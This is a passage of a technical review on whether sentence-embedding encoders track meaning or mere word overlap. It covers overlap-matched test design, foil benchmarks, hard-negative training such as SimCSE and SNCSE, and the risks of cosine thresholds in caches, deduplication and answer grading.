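The robustness test in SAGE is an extreme case of this pattern. Goel and colleagues made meaning-preserving copies of long documents by capitalizing random letters, deleting every tenth character, or replacing letters with digits (such as "e" with "3"), which alters many of the original word forms. They made meaning-changing copies by shuffling the sentences or words, which keeps every word intact. The five encoders scored between 0.011 and 0.319 out of 1, but we can't tell from these scores whether the encoders failed to track meaning or reacted to the damaged spelling.

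Overlap can also favor the paraphrase, as in Sentence Smith's PAWS set, where even an encoder that only averages fixed word vectors scored well.

### How an encoder that tracks meaning can score zero

Suppose an encoder's cosine is 0.60 plus 0.40 times the overlap, minus 0.10 if the meaning is reversed. This invented encoder responds to every reversal. With Frias's typical overlaps of 0.72 and 0.06, its cosines with the anchor are:

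| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The AUROC in a natural test set then follows in four steps:

1. The test compares reversals at high overlap (0.79) with restatements at low overlap (0.62).
2. The extra shared words raise the reversal's cosine by 0.26, and the reversed meaning lowers it by 0.10. The reversal therefore comes out 0.16 ahead.
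3. Real cosines vary between sentences, so let each one move by up to 0.08 in either direction. The reversals now lie between 0.71 and 0.87 and the restatements between 0.54 and 0.70.
4. The two ranges don't meet, so every restatement scores below every reversal and the AUROC is exactly 0.

At equal overlap, the same encoder separates paraphrases from reversals well. High-overlap paraphrases have cosines between 0.81 and 0.97, mostly above those of the reversals, and the AUROC is about 0.93 if the cosines are spread evenly within their ranges.

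Without the 0.10 penalty, the encoder ignores meaning altogether. Its AUROC is still 0 in the natural test but falls to 0.5 at equal overlap. So the natural test gives the same score to an encoder that responds to every reversal and one that responds to none.

### The matched experiment

Frias built a test set with all four kinds of variant for every anchor. One task used hypotheses that agree or conflict with the anchor, and the other used rewritten instructions that keep or lose the original constraint. Each task had ten anchors, for 80 pairs in total. A hand-written first version failed a check because average overlap should have matched between the two classes but was 0.721 in one and 0.520 in the other. Frias therefore had a model generate the final version and matched overlap for each anchor, without using an encoder.

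The experiment tested nine configurations of seven encoders. Some differed only in the prefix added to each text or in how many of the embedding's numbers they kept. Nine configurations and two tasks give 18 results for each comparison.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Natural pattern: high-overlap reversals against low-overlap restatements | Exactly 0.000 in 13 of 18 results, at most 0.040 in the rest |
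| Same against opposite meaning, at equal overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Reversals against paraphrases at an overlap of about 0.72, two strongest configurations | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| High against low overlap, with the meaning held constant | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The last row is a control for the experiment. Every configuration separated high from low overlap almost perfectly, so the encoders were working and wording strongly affected all of them.

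With overlap held equal, the configurations differed widely. The two strongest, based on the encoders bge and mxbai, separated reversals from paraphrases with AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.895 on the hypotheses and 0.790 and 0.820 on the constraints. The weakest, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 with its embeddings cut to 256 dimensions, scored 0.535 and 0.440, no better than guessing. The objection therefore holds for some encoders but not others, and the natural comparison could not distinguish the two groups.

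The same pattern misled Frias during the study. In the first analysis, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 combinations of configuration and anchor, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3, and Frias briefly treated this as a main finding. But at equal overlap, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias suspects that the common belief that embeddings can't represent negation comes partly from tests with the natural pattern.

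The experiment is small. If an encoder performs at chance, the standard error of an AUROC with *n* pairs of each kind is √((2*n* + 1) / (12*n*²)). For *n* = 10 this is 0.13, so a score from about 0.24 to 0.76 is compatible with chance. The 95% interval for the best result, 0.900, runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 matched comparisons of reversals with paraphrases were clearly above chance. Picking the two strongest configurations after seeing the results also makes them look somewhat better than they would on new sentences.

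One annotator labelled all the pairs. One operator used one model to generate the sentences, which are short software and clinical instructions in one project's style. Results on HEROS, a larger set, support the main conclusion, because some encoders responded more to an antonym than to a random word at equal word overlap and others did not.

### Why failure on natural inputs still matters

Most software that uses embeddings compares them by cosine similarity, whatever other information they contain. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), seven of the eight kinds of task in the MTEB benchmark use similarity between embeddings. Frias argues that the inputs to deployed systems have the natural pattern, so an encoder that fails on that pattern will fail in use, even if it does well at equal overlap.

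Frias had two older sentence sets with this pattern. On one, with eight pairs of each kind, the AUROC was 0.000. On the other, with 30 altered and 10 faithful rewrites, it was 0.267 (95% interval 0.110 to 0.438). Frias also tried mxbai, one of the two strongest encoders in the matched test, in a deployed check, where it did no better than chance.

However, the natural pattern varies more than the averages of 0.72 and 0.06 suggest. Overlap for faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in one of Frias's collections and from 0.06 to 0.79 in another. A test at one fixed overlap can't predict an encoder's performance on both collections.

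As the results for negation in CLIP showed, cosine similarity can also hide information that an embedding does contain. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared three ways of getting a sentence embedding from a transformer: averaging the word vectors, taking the summary token's vector, and taking a random word's vector. In Electra, the averages and the summary tokens were almost at right angles, but simple classifiers trained on either did about equally well on a large set of language tasks. In RoBERTa, all three embeddings were close together, but classifiers trained on them performed differently. The distance between embeddings was therefore a poor guide to the information they contained. It may be a better guide in encoders trained for similarity, since the models tested were general transformers.

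Alshehri and colleagues measured how adding "not" changes a text embedding in CLIP. The change was 31% as long as the embedding, and scoring images by that change alone ranked them for "not X" with an AUROC of 0.70. The signal was stronger for "not a" than for "no".

The choice between a matched and a natural test therefore depends on how the encoder will be used. Someone who plans to retrain the encoder, or to train a classifier on its embeddings, needs to know whether it can make the distinction at all, which the matched test measures. Someone who will compare cosines directly needs the result of a natural test on sentences like the ones the software will receive.

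### Foils that give themselves away

An encoder can also pass a test without tracking meaning if it can recognise the foils by some other feature. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for tests in which a system must choose between a correct caption for a picture and a foil. The existing benchmarks had used simple rules to generate their foils, which produced implausible captions such as "The grass is eating the horse".

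Two programs that had no access to the pictures beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten benchmark tasks. One, called Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. Each chose the caption it rated higher.

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement in three steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote new foils, with instructions to keep them grammatical and sensible.
2. People removed any foil that still fitted the picture. If a caption mentions a child, for example, changing "child" to "girl" may leave it true.
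3. For each pair, the researchers calculated how much higher the correct caption scored than the foil on plausibility and on grammar. They sorted the pairs into a grid by these two gaps, matched each square with its mirror image, and discarded random pairs from the fuller square until both had the same number.

After the third step, the correct caption was equally likely to be the more or the less plausible one. The blind programs' accuracy fell to 49–50%, which is chance. The 17 CLIP models scored 51% to 67% on foils that swapped two objects, compared with 99% for people.

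SugarCrepe has no foils with an added "not", because Hsieh and colleagues concluded that a system could pick out such foils just by looking for the word, however well they were written. A test of sentence encoders can avoid this by putting "not" in correct answers too, as SemAntoNeg does.

A sentence encoder compares each candidate with an anchor, so fluency is a less direct clue than in a caption test, but it could still matter. In Sentence Smith's ChatGPT set, annotators rated the foil less fluent than the original about twice as often as they rated it more fluent. If the paraphrases are about as fluent as the originals, a program that always chose the more fluent candidate, and guessed when they were equal, would be right 60% to 64% of the time. The 29 encoders averaged 58%. This doesn't show that any encoder uses fluency, but it is a reason to report a fluency baseline beside the scores.

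### Encoders that react to any edit

An encoder that lowers its similarity score for every small edit, whether or not the meaning changes, would do well on many foil tests. Detecting this requires small edits that preserve the meaning. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) calls these "hard positives" and adds them to two caption benchmarks. For "cutting board next to pan", the foil replaces "next to" with "far from", and the hard positive replaces it with "near". The set has 27,443 hard positives that replace a word or phrase and 28,748 that swap two phrases.

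A system passes an item only if both correct captions score above the foil. Under this stricter rule, guessing passes 33.3% of items instead of the usual 50%. The original CLIP's accuracy on the replacement items fell from 61.6% to 46.8%, but this 14.9-point drop is less alarming than it looks because chance accuracy fell by 16.7 points.

DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP trained on foils, fell much further, from 87.6% to 48.9%. It ranked the foil between the two correct captions in 40.1% of items, compared with 23.2% for the original CLIP and 33.3% for guessing. People scored 97% under both rules. Much of DAC-LLM's advantage on the original benchmark therefore came from scoring altered captions lower in general.

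The size of the control edit also matters. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) studied language models rather than encoders, but the problem is the same. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of them, but rewording one sentence changed it in 14.1%, so the first figure alone doesn't show gender bias. The paper therefore recommends comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests from an earlier medical study still showed a significant effect. The control still revealed clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

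The inserted articles in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* are such a control, but most tests of sentence encoders have no equivalent.

### How much does harmless rewording matter?

Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, measured how encoders cope with changes that should make little difference. A language model, Gemma 3, rewrote the texts in existing benchmarks for tasks such as search and classification. It used eight transformations in three groups:

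- **Wording:** paraphrasing, translating into another language and back, and switching between formal and informal style.
- **Length:** expanding, summarising, and expanding and then summarising.
- **Language:** translating all the texts into one randomly chosen language, or each text into a different one.

Across 11 encoders and 19 English datasets, the average score fell by 8.4 points. Larger encoders scored higher both before and after the changes, but in the three families tested the gap stayed at around five points. The changes also reordered the encoders, and NV-Embed-v2 fell from first to fourth. On 13 multilingual datasets, the average drop was only about 2 points.

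The 8.4-point drop overstates the effect of harmless rewording. Several of the encoders work only in English, so translation tests an ability they were never meant to have. Without the language group, the drop in English was 4.6 points. Summaries also leave out details and expansions add them, so both keep the main point but not the whole meaning.

The rewriting introduced some errors, although human checks suggest that it was mostly faithful. Annotators rated the English rewrites 4.09 out of 5 on average for making the change while keeping the meaning. In a separate check, people rated the similarity of sentence pairs before and after rewriting, and 88% to 96% of ratings changed by at most one point on a 0-to-5 scale. *PTEB* (2025), HTEB's forerunner, shows why such checks must cover each language. Its paraphrases averaged 4.05 out of 5 for similarity to the original, but 13% of those in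 Hausa scored 0.

HTEB contains no foils, so an encoder that registered only the topic of a text could lose few points on it, though it would fail a foil test badly. The benchmark also measures performance on whole tasks, not the cosine between a sentence and its rewording. Its results complement foil tests but can't replace them.

### Two paraphrases and one foil

Two benchmarks from 2024 have items that combine differently worded sentences with the same meaning and a similarly worded foil with a different meaning. *VISLA Benchmark* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) uses triplets of captions. In one triplet, the equivalent captions are "There is a white horse pulling a trolley behind it" and "The trolley is being pulled by a white horse in front of it". The foil copies the first caption but puts the trolley in front of the horse.

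In the text-only test, an encoder passes an item if the two correct captions have a higher cosine with each other than either has with the foil. One of three pairs must score highest, so random guessing passes 33.3% of items. All 54 models in the study failed on the horse example. The two correct captions have a token Jaccard of only 0.38, while the foil has 0.67 with the first and 0.60 with the second, so a program that only measured word overlap would also fail.

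VISLA has 973 general triplets and 640 about the positions of objects. Dumpala and colleagues also report a separate accuracy with each correct caption as the anchor. When the first caption is the anchor, the foil is closer to it in wording than the second caption is, as in a natural test. When the second caption is the anchor, both other sentences differ from it in wording, so the foil usually has much less of an advantage. The table shows both accuracies, and guessing would give 50% on each.

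| Encoder | General, anchor worded like the foil | General, anchor worded differently | Positions, anchor worded like the foil | Positions, anchor worded differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 35.1% | 84.9% | 45.9% | 53.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 60.1% | 93.2% | 46.6% | 54.4% |
| Sentence-T5-xl | 72.7% | 94.6% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| Angle-Llama-7b-nli-v2 | 79.3% | 95.9% | 61.4% | 56.4% |

On the general triplets, much of the failure disappears when the anchor's wording no longer favors the foil, as in Frias's experiment. On the triplets about positions, the encoders still score close to chance under that condition. Word overlap can't be the main explanation there, so these results are better evidence that the embeddings represent spatial relations poorly.

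The larger successor, *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues), adds a second correct caption to 4,757 SugarCrepe items. For "A tractor and two boats beside the water", the foil has "far from the water" and the new caption is "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The language model Mistral 7B wrote the new captions, a second instance checked them, and two experts corrected the remaining errors. The table shows text-only results for nine encoders, and guessing would again score 33.3%.

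| Foil | Nine encoders | People |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | 91.0% to 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Replaced attribute | 73.9% to 87.1% | 98.3% |
| Replaced relation | 70.4% to 81.4% | 96.7% |
| Swapped attributes | 24.0% to 49.3% | 93.3% |
| Swapped objects | 15.5% to 47.4% | 96.7% |

The encoders nearly match people when one object replaces another, probably because the new noun also changes the topic. Swaps keep all the same words, and four of the nine encoders scored below chance when objects changed places.

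Adding the second correct caption also changes which models score higher. ALBEF and XVLM, two models that combine images and text, beat CLIP on all five of these kinds of foil in SugarCrepe. They did worse than CLIP on all five in SugarCrepe++, where they had to score both correct captions above the foil.

### What a valid test set contains

A valid test set has a close and a distant paraphrase, and a close and a distant reversal, for every anchor. VISLA and SugarCrepe++ lack only the close paraphrase, which differs from the anchor by only a word. The set by Kamath and colleagues has the close paraphrase but not the distant one. Papers should report scores separately for each level of word overlap, because an average can hide opposite results.

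Test makers then have to measure word overlap, since intending to match it isn't enough. *MahaParaphrase* (2025), a set of Marathi sentence pairs, sorts paraphrases and non-paraphrases into the same five bands of word overlap, from 0–20% to 80–100%, so that researchers can compare the two classes within a band.

Further requirements concern the sentences themselves:

- **Fluent foils.** Programs that rate grammar or plausibility without the anchor should do no better than chance at picking out the foil. Words such as "not" should be as common in correct answers as in foils.
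- **Controls of the same size.** Each type of edit needs a harmless counterpart that changes about as many tokens, such as "ease" for "reduce" beside "increase" for "reduce".
- **Checked labels.** At least two people should confirm that each paraphrase keeps the meaning and that each foil changes it in the intended way, in every language the test covers.
- **Several authors.** Frias warns against testing an encoder only on sentences written by the people who built the system, because the link between wording and meaning varies from one collection to another.

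The set also has to be large enough to tell encoders apart. With 100 pairs of each kind instead of ten, the range of AUROCs consistent with guessing narrows from 0.24–0.76 to about 0.42–0.58. A word-overlap measure such as token Jaccard should be scored on the same pairs, because an AUROC far from 0.5 would show that overlap still predicts the answer.

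## Does training on altered sentences teach encoders to track meaning?

Training on altered sentences can greatly raise an encoder's scores on negation tests. The gains are much smaller on kinds of edits missing from the training data, and performance on search and clustering often falls. An encoder can also learn to spot features that the altered sentences happen to share, such as the word "not" or the style of the model that wrote them.

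### Why a close negative has more influence than a random one

Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, extended contrastive training by giving each anchor a hard negative. For an anchor *a*, its match *p*, its hard negative *h* and other non-matches *n*, the training process tries to make this quantity, the loss, small:

−log [ e^(sim(*a*, *p*)/τ) / ( e^(sim(*a*, *p*)/τ) + e^(sim(*a*, *h*)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(*a*, *n*)/τ) ) ]

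The sum covers the matches and hard negatives of the other anchors in the same training batch. The temperature τ is a constant, often 0.05, and a lower value gives the closest non-matches more influence.

Training adjusts the encoder according to the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when a cosine changes. For any non-match, the gradient is the non-match's share of the fraction's denominator, divided by τ. The table shows these shares for an invented example with τ = 0.05.

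| Text compared with the anchor | Cosine | e^(cosine/τ) | Share of the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 8.9 million | 11.9% |
| Foil | 0.90 | 65.7 million | 88.0% |
| 255 random sentences | 0.30 each | 403 each | 0.1% in total |

The foil has about 163,000 times as much influence as any one random sentence. It raises the loss from 0.01 to 2.13. Without it, the encoder has almost nothing left to learn from this anchor.

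The foil's influence shrinks quickly once the encoder ranks it below the paraphrase. If the foil's cosine fell to 0.60, its share would be less than 2%. The loss therefore trains the encoder to rank the two correctly but does little to push the foil much further away.

### Contradictions as hard negatives

Gao and colleagues took their hard negatives from natural language inference data. For each starting sentence in these datasets, annotators had written one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. SimCSE uses the starting sentence as the anchor, the true sentence as the match and the false one as the hard negative.

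Adding the false sentences raised the encoder's score on a standard similarity benchmark from 84.9 to 86.2, where 100 means perfect rank correlation with human ratings. Halving or doubling their weight made almost no difference. Adding the "might be true" sentences as further hard negatives lowered the score to 85.3.

A gain of 1.3 points is small, though this kind of benchmark contains few pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. The effect is clearer on foils. Retraining on inference data made SimCSE more sensitive to "not" in HEROS, and encoders with this kind of training also did best on SemAntoNeg. These encoders improved on foils despite seeing few in training, since annotators wrote the contradictions in the inference data freely instead of editing the original sentences.

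### Negated sentences as "soft" negatives

In *SNCSE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for closer negatives that need no annotators. They observed that in unsupervised SimCSE, only the matches repeat the anchor's words, so an encoder can learn to treat shared words as shared meaning.

To break this link, they took a million sentences from Wikipedia and used a parser and a set of rules to negate each one, producing sentences such as "Tom and Jerry did not become good friends". They left out antonyms.

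A negated sentence is still about the same topic as the original, so they did not want the encoder to treat it like a random sentence. They defined *d* as the cosine of the anchor and its negation minus the cosine of the anchor and its match, and added a second term to the loss:

max(0, *d* + 0.1) + max(0, −*d* − 0.3)

This term is zero when the negation scores between 0.1 and 0.3 below the match. If the match has a cosine of 0.98, a negation at 0.80 gets no penalty. One at 0.95 is too close and gets a penalty of 0.07, and one at 0.50 is too far away and gets 0.18.

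The researchers compared this "soft" treatment with three alternatives, using the average score over seven similarity datasets.

| Treatment of the negated sentences | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 78.21 |
| Used as matches | 77.11 |
| Used as ordinary non-matches | 74.37 |
| Used as soft negatives | 78.97 |

Using negations as ordinary non-matches did more harm than using them as matches. This fits the human ratings in SICK, where people rated a sentence and its negation as fairly closely related. SICK also accounts for most of the benefit of soft negatives. Scores rose by 4.1 points on SICK, while changes on the other six datasets ranged from −0.9 to +1.1.

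Soft negatives only modestly lowered the similarity between a sentence and its negation. The most common cosine was about 0.90, compared with 0.93 for SimCSE. Training also always used the anchor itself as the positive, so the loss never penalised the encoder for placing a negation closer to the anchor than a paraphrase. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.78 would still rank below a negation at 0.90.

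### Are negated sentences too similar to the anchor?

Wang, Zhi and colleagues (2025) raise the opposite concern in *Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning with Syntactically Aligned Negative Samples*. They argue that soft negatives overlap too much with the original sentence. Because only the negation words differ, they write, an encoder can't learn the subtler effects of vocabulary and grammar.

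Their alternative hides some of a sentence's words, has a language model fill the gaps, and repeats this several times. In every round, each noun or verb has a 45% chance of being hidden, and each punctuation mark has a 5% chance. For example, "His wife moved to Australia in 1956 along with a daughter" became "They moved to london in 2013, with their son".

When minimally perturbed negatives were added to four training methods and several base models, the average similarity score rose in all 14 comparisons. However, half of the gains were 0.16 points or less, and each result came from a single training run. Accuracy on classification tasks rose for two of the methods and fell for the other two.

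The team also gave the new negatives a higher temperature, which reduces their influence. At 0.08, the value they used with SimCSE, the foil in the first table would have a share of less than 1% instead of 88%. They tested this adjustment on an encoder trained on data from Zhang and colleagues, whose SynCSE prompts produce both matches and hard negatives. The encoder scored 84.99 without the new negatives, 83.07 with them at full strength, and 85.83 with them at the higher temperature.

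Both studies found that close negatives at full strength hurt performance on similarity benchmarks. Neither settles the argument about overlap, because neither tested its encoders on triplets with a paraphrase and a foil. The negatives in the 2025 study also change so much of the sentence that an encoder could reject many of them by topic.

### Training on many kinds of negation

Truong and colleagues measured the effect on negation directly. They started with 50,000 sentences from a public dataset and had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions of each:

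- **Verbal:** the plane "is not flying".
- **Absolute:** "there is no" plane flying.
- **Affixal:** the "non-flying" plane.
- **Lexical:** the plane "is grounded".

GPT-3.5 also wrote two hedged versions, one with a single word such as "reportedly" and one with a phrase such as "not entirely clear". When the prompt didn't specify a hedge, the model kept using the same few, so the researchers put a random one from a list of 179 into each prompt. They discarded versions that differed too much from the original, which left 31,000 anchors. Each negated version served as a non-match and each hedged version as a match, which gave 248,000 triplets.

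The table compares the encoder MPNet before and after training on these triplets. The first four rows are tests of negation, and the rest come from the general benchmark MTEB.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: choosing between paragraphs that differ in a negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: search queries that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Cannot: similarity ratings for negated sentences | 34.9 | 55.7 |
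| M3-Counterfactual: altered biomedical statements | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| Classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of all 56 MTEB datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Truong and colleagues describe the general performance as comparable, since the average fell by only 1.7 points. But the search score fell by about a sixth, and search is one of the main uses of sentence encoders. The gain in classification came largely from sentiment datasets, where negation often determines the answer.

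The negated sentences seem to cause both the gain on NevIR and the loss on search. Training on the new negations without the hedges raised NevIR to 35.7 but lowered the search score on a smaller set of benchmarks from 48.5 to 30.9. Training on the hedges with only the source dataset's original negatives kept the search score at 48.8, but NevIR reached only 9.8. Using both kinds of new sentence gave 40.6 on NevIR and 34.6 on search. More training data increased both effects, and the researchers found the best balance at about 150,000 triplets.

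Petcu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. Training on their generated queries and documents improved results on negation but lowered them on MS MARCO, a large general search benchmark. They conclude that a lack of suitable training data may not be the only reason these systems struggle with negation.

Training an encoder to push denials of a claim away from the query makes it worse at search, because searchers often want documents that deny the claim as well as those that support it.

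### Re-weighting the embedding

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* describes a method that needs less computation and leaves the encoder unchanged. It learns a weight for each number in the embedding and multiplies the numbers by these weights before computing the cosine similarity, so numbers that change with negation can count for more.

The paper describes a trade-off between topic and negation. In the invented example below, the first two numbers of each embedding represent the topic and the third represents negation.

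| Sentence | Embedding | Cosine with anchor | Cosine after multiplying the third number by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (1, 0, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| Negated copy | (1, 0, −0.2) | 0.92 | 0 |
| Affirmative sentence on another topic | (0, 1, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.50 |

The larger weight separates the anchor from its negation but places it closer to an unrelated sentence than to that negation. This might suit a program that checks whether two statements agree, but it would make for a very poor search engine.

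The method's results also depend on the data used to learn the weights. Weights learned from simple negations of sentences in a similarity benchmark raised accuracy on SemAntoNeg by 2.4 points on average, while those learned from SemAntoNeg's own examples raised it by 11 to 16 points. SemAntoNeg combines negation with antonyms, so much of what the weights capture seems specific to one kind of item.

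### Training and testing on the same rules

The problem is clearest when the same program generates both the training sentences and the test. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* trained encoders to match words with their dictionary definitions. It used the same five rules to turn correct definitions into hard negatives for training and for the test. The test words did not appear in training, so the encoders couldn't memorise the answers, but they had seen every type of edit.

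The table shows the AUROC of two encoders with the same design, one of which also learned from hard negatives.

| Rule | Without hard negatives | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | 0.528 | 0.984 |
| Use the definition of a different type of thing | 0.472 | 0.976 |
| Replace a word with its antonym | 0.946 | 0.964 |
| Use the definition of a word with the same prefix | 0.919 | 0.928 |
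| Use the definition of a random word with the same part of speech | 0.962 | 0.962 |

The jump from 0.528 to 0.984 on negation has a simpler explanation than the encoder learning to track meaning. Correct definitions seldom contain "not", and the rule inserted it only into wrong ones. An encoder could therefore do well by moving every definition with "not" away from the words it might define, without representing what the "not" applies to.

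The second row is also suspicious. Its rule replaces a definition such as "the capital city of France" with one such as "a multinational technology corporation", which should be easy to reject. An encoder that scores 0.962 on random definitions should not score below 0.5 here. The rule may not work as described, in which case the near-perfect score after training could partly reflect a feature that the rule leaves behind.

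Training with hard negatives did not help the encoder find the right definition in a large collection. The right definition was among the first ten results for 65.7% of words without hard negatives and 65.1% with them.

The effect of hard negatives also depends on how they enter the loss. The main version used a separate term that pushes each one away with a force that doesn't depend on the batch. A variant that put them into the contrastive loss instead, as SimCSE does, was slightly better at finding definitions (66.6% against 65.4% for the corresponding main version), but its AUROC on negation fell from 0.980 to 0.798. The paper attributes the drop to larger batches diluting the influence of each hard negative. Another likely reason is that the contrastive loss, unlike AUROC, only compares texts that share an anchor.

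### Recognising negatives by their origin

Language models can write more varied negatives than a fixed set of rules, but their output may have a recognisable style. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* tested this with search encoders, using about 10,000 training queries for each of four benchmarks. Some of the non-matching documents were "mined" from existing documents that a word-matching program had ranked highly for the query, and others were written by a language model. Scores are NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

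| Non-matching documents per query | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15 mined | 64.65 |
| Generated only, from a simple prompt | 1.71 |
| Generated only, each violating one requirement of the query | 11.45 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated from a simple prompt | 63.05 |
| 15 mined and 3 generated to violate one requirement, with a correction to the loss | 66.55 |

Encoders trained only on generated negatives were almost useless for search. Every matching document in training came from the original collection and every hard negative came from the language model, so an encoder could lower its loss by detecting the model's style. That doesn't help when all the documents in a search come from the original collection. More careful edits raised the average score to only 11.45, and scores on two of the four benchmarks stayed close to zero.

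Mixing in mined documents made the shortcut less harmful but did not remove it. Early in training, a generated document had 1.3 times as much influence on the loss as a mined one. By the end it had about 0.005 times as much, because the encoder had learned to reject generated documents easily. The generated documents also showed a recognisable pattern before this training, when the embeddings of about 24% of them fell into clusters that contained no other kind of text, compared with 3% for the more careful edits.

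The correction in the last row adds a loss term that spreads the similarities of the generated documents over the same range as those of the mined ones. A document's similarity score is then less indicative of whether it was generated or mined. On the TriviaQA benchmark, the score was 56.75 with mined documents alone, 57.61 with careful edits but no correction, 57.11 with the correction but simple prompts, and 59.02 with both careful edits and the correction.

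These results concern documents, which offer more clues to their origin than a single sentence does. Generated negatives can also work well. Pan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Matters*, had language models write negatives of varying similarity to the query and trained encoders on the easier ones first. Their encoders scored higher on MTEB than encoders trained with earlier methods of generating negatives.

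An encoder can use a sentence's origin as a shortcut when matches and non-matches come from different sources. In the triplets by Truong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote both the hedged matches and the negated non-matches, so its style alone can't separate them, but the encoder could still learn to look for typical hedging and negating words. In the definition study, the matches came from dictionaries and the non-matches from rules, so any trace left by a rule would identify the wrong answer.

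### Do the gains carry over to new edits?

A high score on foils is good evidence that an encoder tracks meaning only if its training did not include the same kinds of edits, or at least not edits from the same source. Li and colleagues point out that their system can generate new test data on demand, so an encoder cannot have seen the test items. But an encoder trained on other output from the system would already have seen its five kinds of edits and the recurring patterns in its generated text, such as garbled names.

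Truong and colleagues also tested NegMPNet, a version of MPNet that another team had trained on about 80,000 sentence pairs from negation datasets, including the training portion of Cannot. On the Cannot test, NegMPNet scored 69.4, about twice MPNet's 34.9 and the highest of the four encoders, so judged on that test alone it would seem to understand negation best. But on ExcluIR, which includes queries such as a request for an actor's films except a named one, it scored 46.8, below both MPNet's 69.3 and the 50 expected from guessing.

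The results for Truong and colleagues' own encoder are more encouraging. Its score on NevIR rose from 8.1 to 40.6. Crowd workers wrote the NevIR queries, the paragraphs are much longer than the training sentences, and a check for overlapping phrases found little shared text. The rise is therefore hard to explain by GPT-3.5's style or by memorised sentences. The encoder must have learned something general about negation, though it still fails on most pairs. Jina's encoder and NegMPNet, which had learned mainly from plain negated verbs, scored only 14.6 and 18.1 on NevIR. Truong and colleagues conclude that the variety of the negations matters more than their number.

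Even so, their encoder gained only 3.8 points on ExcluIR. Queries with "apart from" exclude an item from a set, and none of the four types of negation in the training data does that.

The definition study includes a similar case, phrases like "toy gun", in which the first word excludes the thing from the category that the second word names. The right paraphrase of "toy gun" describes something that looks like a gun but is not one. The encoder that reached an AUROC of 0.98 on inserted negations ranked the right paraphrase first for 7.0% of such phrases, compared with 6.5% before training. This comparison is less direct than the one with ExcluIR, because finding one phrase among 4,000 is harder than telling two definitions apart. Still, the result suggests that the encoder did not learn a general concept of exclusion.

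None of these studies reports how the trained encoders treat a changed name, number or date. The most informative experiment would leave one kind of edit out of training and test on it, for example by training on inserted negations and testing on antonyms, with a different program or person writing the test. Outsiders can seldom run such an experiment on a published encoder because they don't know which negatives its makers used. Not knowing this also makes it harder to interpret the good results of recent encoders on negation in *ALEE*. Inserting "not" is the easiest edit to generate in bulk, so an encoder may do well on negation because its training data contained many examples. In that case, its negation score is weak evidence of how it handles other changes.

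## What do the results mean for software that relies on similarity scores?

Many programs treat two texts as equivalent when their cosine similarity exceeds a fixed threshold. Such a program can accept a sentence that says the opposite of the original. In the one deployed check that Frias audited from end to end, the check accepted every altered sentence. Changing the encoder or the threshold did not fix the problem, and NLI models helped on some sentences but not others.

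### Where programs act on a similarity score

The table lists four common uses, with a typical or default threshold for each.

| Use | What the program needs to know | Cosine threshold | Possible result of a foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing stored answers | Does the old answer fit the new question? | 0.80 | The user gets the answer to a different question |
| Removing duplicates | Does this document repeat another? | 0.95 | A document that disagrees disappears |
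| Grading answers | Is this answer correct? | 0.80 | A wrong answer passes |
| Checking rewritten instructions | Does the new version say the same? | 0.60 | A changed instruction takes effect |

A semantic cache stores users' questions to a language model together with the model's answers, so that the answers can be reused. As *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes, the cache embeds each new question and finds the nearest stored one. If the cosine similarity between them is high enough, it returns the stored answer without running the model, which saves time and money. This works for "Which city is Canada's capital?" and "What is the capital of Canada?", but not for an example in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026), in which one customer asks how to pause a subscription and another how to cancel it. Microsoft offers a semantic cache in its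 cloud gateway and lets customers set the similarity threshold.

LangChain, a toolkit for building on language models, includes *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter*, which drops documents as redundant at a default cosine similarity threshold of 0.95. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* grades an answer by its cosine similarity to a reference answer. In an example from its documentation, "The sky is yellow" scores 0.918 against "The sky is blue" and passes. The documentation also states that a high score does not mean the answer is correct.

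Frias ran both components at their default thresholds on the matched sentence set, using nine encoder configurations. Depending on the configuration, the grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, and the filter dropped the disagreeing document in 20% to 90% of cases.

### The audit of a deployed check

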